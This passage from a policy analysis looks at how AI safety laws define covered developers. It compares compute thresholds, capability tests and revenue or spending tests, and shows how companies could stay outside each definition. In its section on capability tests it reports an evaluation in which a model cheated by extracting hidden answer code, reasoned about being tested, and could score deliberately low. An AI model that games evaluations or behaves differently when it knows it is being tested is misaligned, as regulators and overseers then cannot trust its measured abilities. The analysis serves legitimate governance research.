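| 1 percent | $3 million | $10,000 |
| 10 percent | $30 million | $100,000 |
| 50 percent | $150 million | $500,000 |

The chances are invented, and actual fines may be well below the maximum, since the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach. Even so, California's fine would be small compared with the $70–100 million that Clark estimated for a training run at the state's threshold. SB 53 probably depends less on the fine than on companies' concern for their reputation and on customers and investors who would object to a false report.

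An EU restriction on a model could cost a large company more than the fine. If a company with a turnover of $10 billion earned a fifth of it in the EU, all from one model, it would lose about $167 million in sales for each month the model was unavailable there. After two months, the loss would exceed the maximum fine.

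## Whether capability tests or company-based rules are harder to game

The two main alternatives to compute thresholds are testing what a model can do and regulating the company that develops it. Either way, the law must define whom it covers, and companies can try to stay outside that definition too.

When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Compute does well on the first criterion and less well on the other two. The criteria do not include how easily a company could avoid the definition.

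### Testing for the danger itself

A capability threshold would impose duties on the developer of any model that reached a set score on, say, a hacking test, so an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 could not escape merely because it took little compute to train. But nobody can measure the score before the model exists. Regulators could once roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used to develop it, as Caputo explains, but the shift away from pre-training has made that prediction less reliable. A developer planning a training run now has less idea which tests its model will pass.

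In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball is the policy writer who compared compute thresholds with bank regulation. They also object that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if discovering one triggers legal duties. The public currently relies on developers for much of what it knows about the risks.

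A compute threshold doesn't have this effect, because a developer can't get below it by staying ignorant of what its model can do. A legislature could require certain developers to run specified tests, but it would then need another definition, probably based on compute or company size, to decide which developers must run them.

### How the setup changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent on it, depending on the harness, which is the software that shows a model each task and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives scores for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort:

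| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions so that less is lost. Astra would be above a legal threshold of 80 percent in every row of the right-hand column and below it in every row of the middle one. Money doesn't explain the difference, since the best run cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter. More reasoning doesn't always help either, since the model did worse on low effort than on none with the Standard harness.

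OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company turned on two settings it already used in its own products. OpenAI investigated because the low scores puzzled it. If a score of 30 percent had triggered legal duties, the company would have had less reason to investigate, and a regulator using the official harness would have recorded 13.3 percent.

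ARC Prize intends to keep publishing both kinds of result. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the other measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A safety law needs the second measurement because users have those features. They may also have tools such as a web browser, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools. But if a rule required testing with the best available setup, the testing would have no clear end, because somebody might find a better setup the next month.

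ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, and the gap between harnesses could be smaller on other tests. A tester measuring hacking skill or knowledge of weapons would still have to make the same choices about memory, tools and effort.

### When the model cheats

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR uses such tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

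METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

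If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, whether the law covered the model would depend on the scoring rule. METR's usual method is reasonable for measuring whether a model can do a task as set. It is less suitable for a law about cyberattacks, because breaking into a test's hidden files is a kind of hacking. A model that cheated more could also get a lower score under that method and fall outside the law.

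Developers control how hard they try to draw out an ability. Models can also recognise tests, as METR saw when GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR depended on OpenAI for access, and under their confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any based on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. According to Ansari, the UK's AI Security Institute likewise relies on agreements with developers to test models and has no legal right to do so. The EU's AI Office does have that right.

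A high score is better evidence than a low one, because a model that completes a dangerous task under fair conditions can do it, while a failure may only reflect poor tools or a half-hearted tester. The law could therefore move a model into the upper tier on any credible high score, but move it out on low scores only if an independent tester produced them. At present, a provider that contests the EU's presumption of systemic risk can submit its own benchmark results.

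### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target of regulation. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and suggest that a legislature could count only spending on compute.

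Supporters of company-based rules compare AI developers with banks. US regulators approve medicines one at a time, which makes sense because a drug usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Regulators treat many financial firms as whole institutions, because a lapse in a firm's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. AI developers also change their products constantly, and a flaw in one model can spread if the company uses that model to train or monitor others.

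Company-based rules would avoid several disputes that compute thresholds cause. A covered company could report regularly on new abilities in anything it trains, stores or uses, so nobody would have to decide whether a fine-tuned model was new. The reports could cover a powerful teacher model that the company never sells, or a product that combines dozens of small models. The law could also address dangers that no model test would reveal, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the company's security.

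A company usually knows its budget before the year begins, so it can tell in advance whether a company-based rule will apply. Staying below the rule's limit also costs more than trimming one training run. French manufacturers do bunch just below 50 employees, but a company with $490 million in revenue would have to give up a lot of growth to stay under SB 53's $500 million threshold and avoid its fairly light duties.

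Research spending is easier to game than revenue. In Hyperdimensional, Ball complained that compute is a cost, which companies try to reduce anyway. Research spending is also a cost, and accountants have some freedom in how they record it. Suppose a developer buys $2 billion of chips, uses them for five years and spends another $700 million a year on research. If the law counts the full cost of the chips when the developer buys them, the total is $2.7 billion in the first year and $700 million in each of the next four, so the developer exceeds $1 billion only in the first year. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' life, the total is $1.1 billion every year. The sample text doesn't specify which method applies.

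Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to divide their spending among several legal entities, but argue that courts and regulators have long experience with this. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company that exists only as a front for its owners, labour law can treat closely integrated firms as one employer, and banking law looks for common control. They also think such attempts would be obvious, because only a few companies work at the frontier. This is convincing for a famous company that splits itself in two, but less so for independent companies with a common investor.

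### Newcomers, spin-offs and state laboratories

Company-based rules that measure revenue can miss developers that have raised a lot of money from investors. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A company like that could train a model above 10^26 operations with no revenue. SB 53 would require it to report safety incidents and publish basic information about any model it released, but not to publish a safety framework.

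A spin-off could have the same advantage. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue makes its AI laboratory a separate firm owned by the company's shareholders. If no shareholder controls both firms, they are no longer affiliates and California doesn't combine their revenues. Even if the new firm earns $600 million in its first year, the heavier duties don't begin until its second, because the law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A test based on planned spending could cover both the start-up and the spin-off from the beginning.

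State-backed laboratories are harder to cover because they may rely on grants and free computing time, so neither revenue nor recorded spending shows their real size. A laboratory that spent $300 million and used $900 million worth of time on a government supercomputer would be below a $1 billion limit unless the law valued that time at market prices. Illinois's new law also seems to leave out a government's own laboratory, though probably not a state-owned company, because it defines a "person" as any of various kinds of business or "any other nongovernmental organization".

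These gaps are one reason California's advisers preferred compute. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) quotes their warning that thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, "may inadvertently ignore key players". LawAI, a legal research institute, agreed in its comments on the advisers' draft, but it wanted compute combined with other measures. It also expected any threshold to become obsolete and thought lawmakers should make definitions quick and easy to update.

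Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the biggest companies will not be enough if models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons. They say they have no very good answer to this larger problem. Similarly, California's legislature found in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

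### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

Most American laws and bills already combine a test of the model with another test. Two invented companies show how much it matters whether a law joins the tests with "and" or "or". Northfield is a start-up with little revenue and a very large model. Calder is an established technology company with a smaller model, trained with about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

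| Test | Northfield | Calder |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Yes (3 × 10^26) | No (6 × 10^25) |
| More than $500 million in yearly revenue | No ($40 million) | Yes ($20 billion) |
| Compute **and** revenue | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compute **or** revenue | Covered | Covered |

If a law applies to developers that exceed a compute limit "and" a revenue limit, a company can avoid it by staying below either one, whichever costs less. If the law says "or", the company has to stay below both. The choice of word can also greatly change how many developers the law covers. If 20 developers exceed the compute limit, 30 exceed the revenue limit and 12 exceed both, "and" covers 12 developers while "or" covers 38 (20 + 30 − 12).

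Some of the extra developers would not be worth regulating. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in revenue would be covered if it trained a small general-purpose model to write product descriptions. A legislature could avoid this by covering any developer above 10^26 operations, and any developer above 10^25 with more than $500 million in revenue. Northfield would meet the first condition, Calder would meet the second, and the supermarket would meet neither. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a related design for deciding whom to audit, with one threshold for general capability and others for particular dangers. Crossing any one of them would be enough.

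SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded a compute limit and cost more than $100 million to train. To reassure small developers, an analysis for the California Assembly stressed that only the legislature could change the $100 million figure. But as computation got cheaper, the fixed dollar figure would have raised the amount of compute a model needed to be covered. At Jack Clark's estimate of $70–100 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought between 1 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations in about 2024. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the same sum would buy roughly 7 × 10^26 to 10^27 six years later, and a model would need at least that much to be covered. This would have kept start-ups outside the law, but it would also have exempted increasingly capable models.

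SB 53 replaced the model's cost with the company's revenue as the test for the heavier duties only. The sponsors first set the revenue limit at $100 million. According to a later analysis for the California Assembly, they raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, and also dropped independent audits and the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Opponents of a rule can thus get companies exempted before it becomes law, without the companies having to restructure or engineer around it.

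Illinois kept California's two limits and restored the audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

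The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its safety framework and published what the law requires. This should make false statements riskier for companies that accept that the law covers them. It does little to check which companies are covered, because a company that wrongly counts 9.5 × 10^25 operations for its only large model never has to hire an auditor. Northfield wouldn't need one either. To check coverage, a state could require a simpler audit of just the operation count from any developer that reports more than half the threshold.

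### General anti-avoidance clauses

A legislature cannot foresee every way around a definition. Tax law often handles this with a general anti-avoidance clause, which lets the authorities disregard an arrangement that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. An EU directive of 2016 requires member states to apply such a clause to corporate tax. The clause covers arrangements that lack valid commercial reasons and have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes.

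A similar clause in an AI law would not cover most techniques that reduce training compute, because those techniques also save money or improve the product. It would work better against artificial divisions, such as when a company trains two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each to work as one product, or arranges for a friendly firm to do the last third of the training.

The EU's Court of Justice has applied the same idea without a written clause. In *Emsland-Stärke*, decided in 2000, a German company claimed export subsidies for starch products that it sent to Switzerland and immediately brought back. The court held that the company could lose the subsidies if the trade defeated the purpose of the rules and the company had artificially created the conditions for payment. The court added that repaying the money was not a penalty, which would have needed a clear legal basis. By analogy, the Commission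 might be able to disregard an artificial split and apply the AI Act's duties from then on, but it would have more trouble fining a provider for not performing them earlier.

Such a clause reduces legal certainty. Under a broad one, a developer planning to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP could no longer rely on the threshold alone and would have to consider whether a regulator might later find its reasons unconvincing. Some developers would respond by avoiding efficient methods or keeping fewer records of why they chose them. The American ban on splitting bank deposits illustrates the risk, because the authorities used it against small businesses with lawful income.

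Narrower clauses create less uncertainty. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids companies from splitting up their services to get below its numerical thresholds, but it allows them to stay small. Illinois has a modest version in its definition of a person, which includes a "group of persons acting in concert". The state could therefore treat two companies that train one model under a joint plan as a single developer and add up their operations. SB 53's definitions contain no such wording.

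Procedural safeguards also help. British tax officials have to consult an independent panel before they use the general anti-abuse rule. An AI regulator could do the same, or give a developer a binding answer about a planned training run.

The EU needs a general anti-avoidance clause less than the American states do, because the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold without proving why it falls below. California and Illinois have no such power, so a developer that uses an artificial arrangement to stay just under 10^26 operations escapes the law unless a court reads the definitions broadly. In those states, a ban on splitting models or companies to stay under the threshold would close the clearest gap without treating developers as suspect for ordinary gains in efficiency.

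### Failures and remedies

Each remedy in the table has a cost, and several would require a change in the law.

| Failure | Possible remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, capable model falls below a compute threshold | Regulator designates it | Duties begin only after the regulator notices |
| Narrow or outdated model falls above it | Provider contests the result | Provider has to prove its case |
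| Fixed number goes out of date | Scheduled review, or a threshold that follows the frontier | Older models stay dangerous after they leave the frontier |
| Distilled student counts as a small model | Student takes on its teacher's duties | Covers weak students, and the regulator must know the teacher |
| Reasoning training or extra inference adds uncounted ability | Capability tests with the developer's best settings | Expensive, with no natural stopping point |
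| Company publishes synthetic data to lower its total | Exempt only data that others generated | Company may disguise who generated it |
| Another company's modification stays just under one-third | Add both companies' compute, with a minimum for the modification | Modifier may not know the original figure |
| One product consists of several smaller models | Add up models that one provider trains and sells together | Overstates the ability of some combinations |
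| Open-source exemption removes compute records | Require records for large open models | Needs a change to the AI Act |
| Chipmaker designs a product just under the limit | Limit several properties at once and cap shipments | More complicated, and slow to catch new designs |
| Developer reports a false total | Audits, cloud records and protection for whistleblowers | Small errors still go unnoticed |
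| Developer gets a deliberately low test score | Independent testers with guaranteed access | Models may recognise the test |
| Well-funded newcomer has no revenue | Add a spending test, joined by "or" | Depends on accounting rules and the value of free computing |
| Companies divide a project between them | Treat those acting together as one | Regulator has to prove a joint plan |
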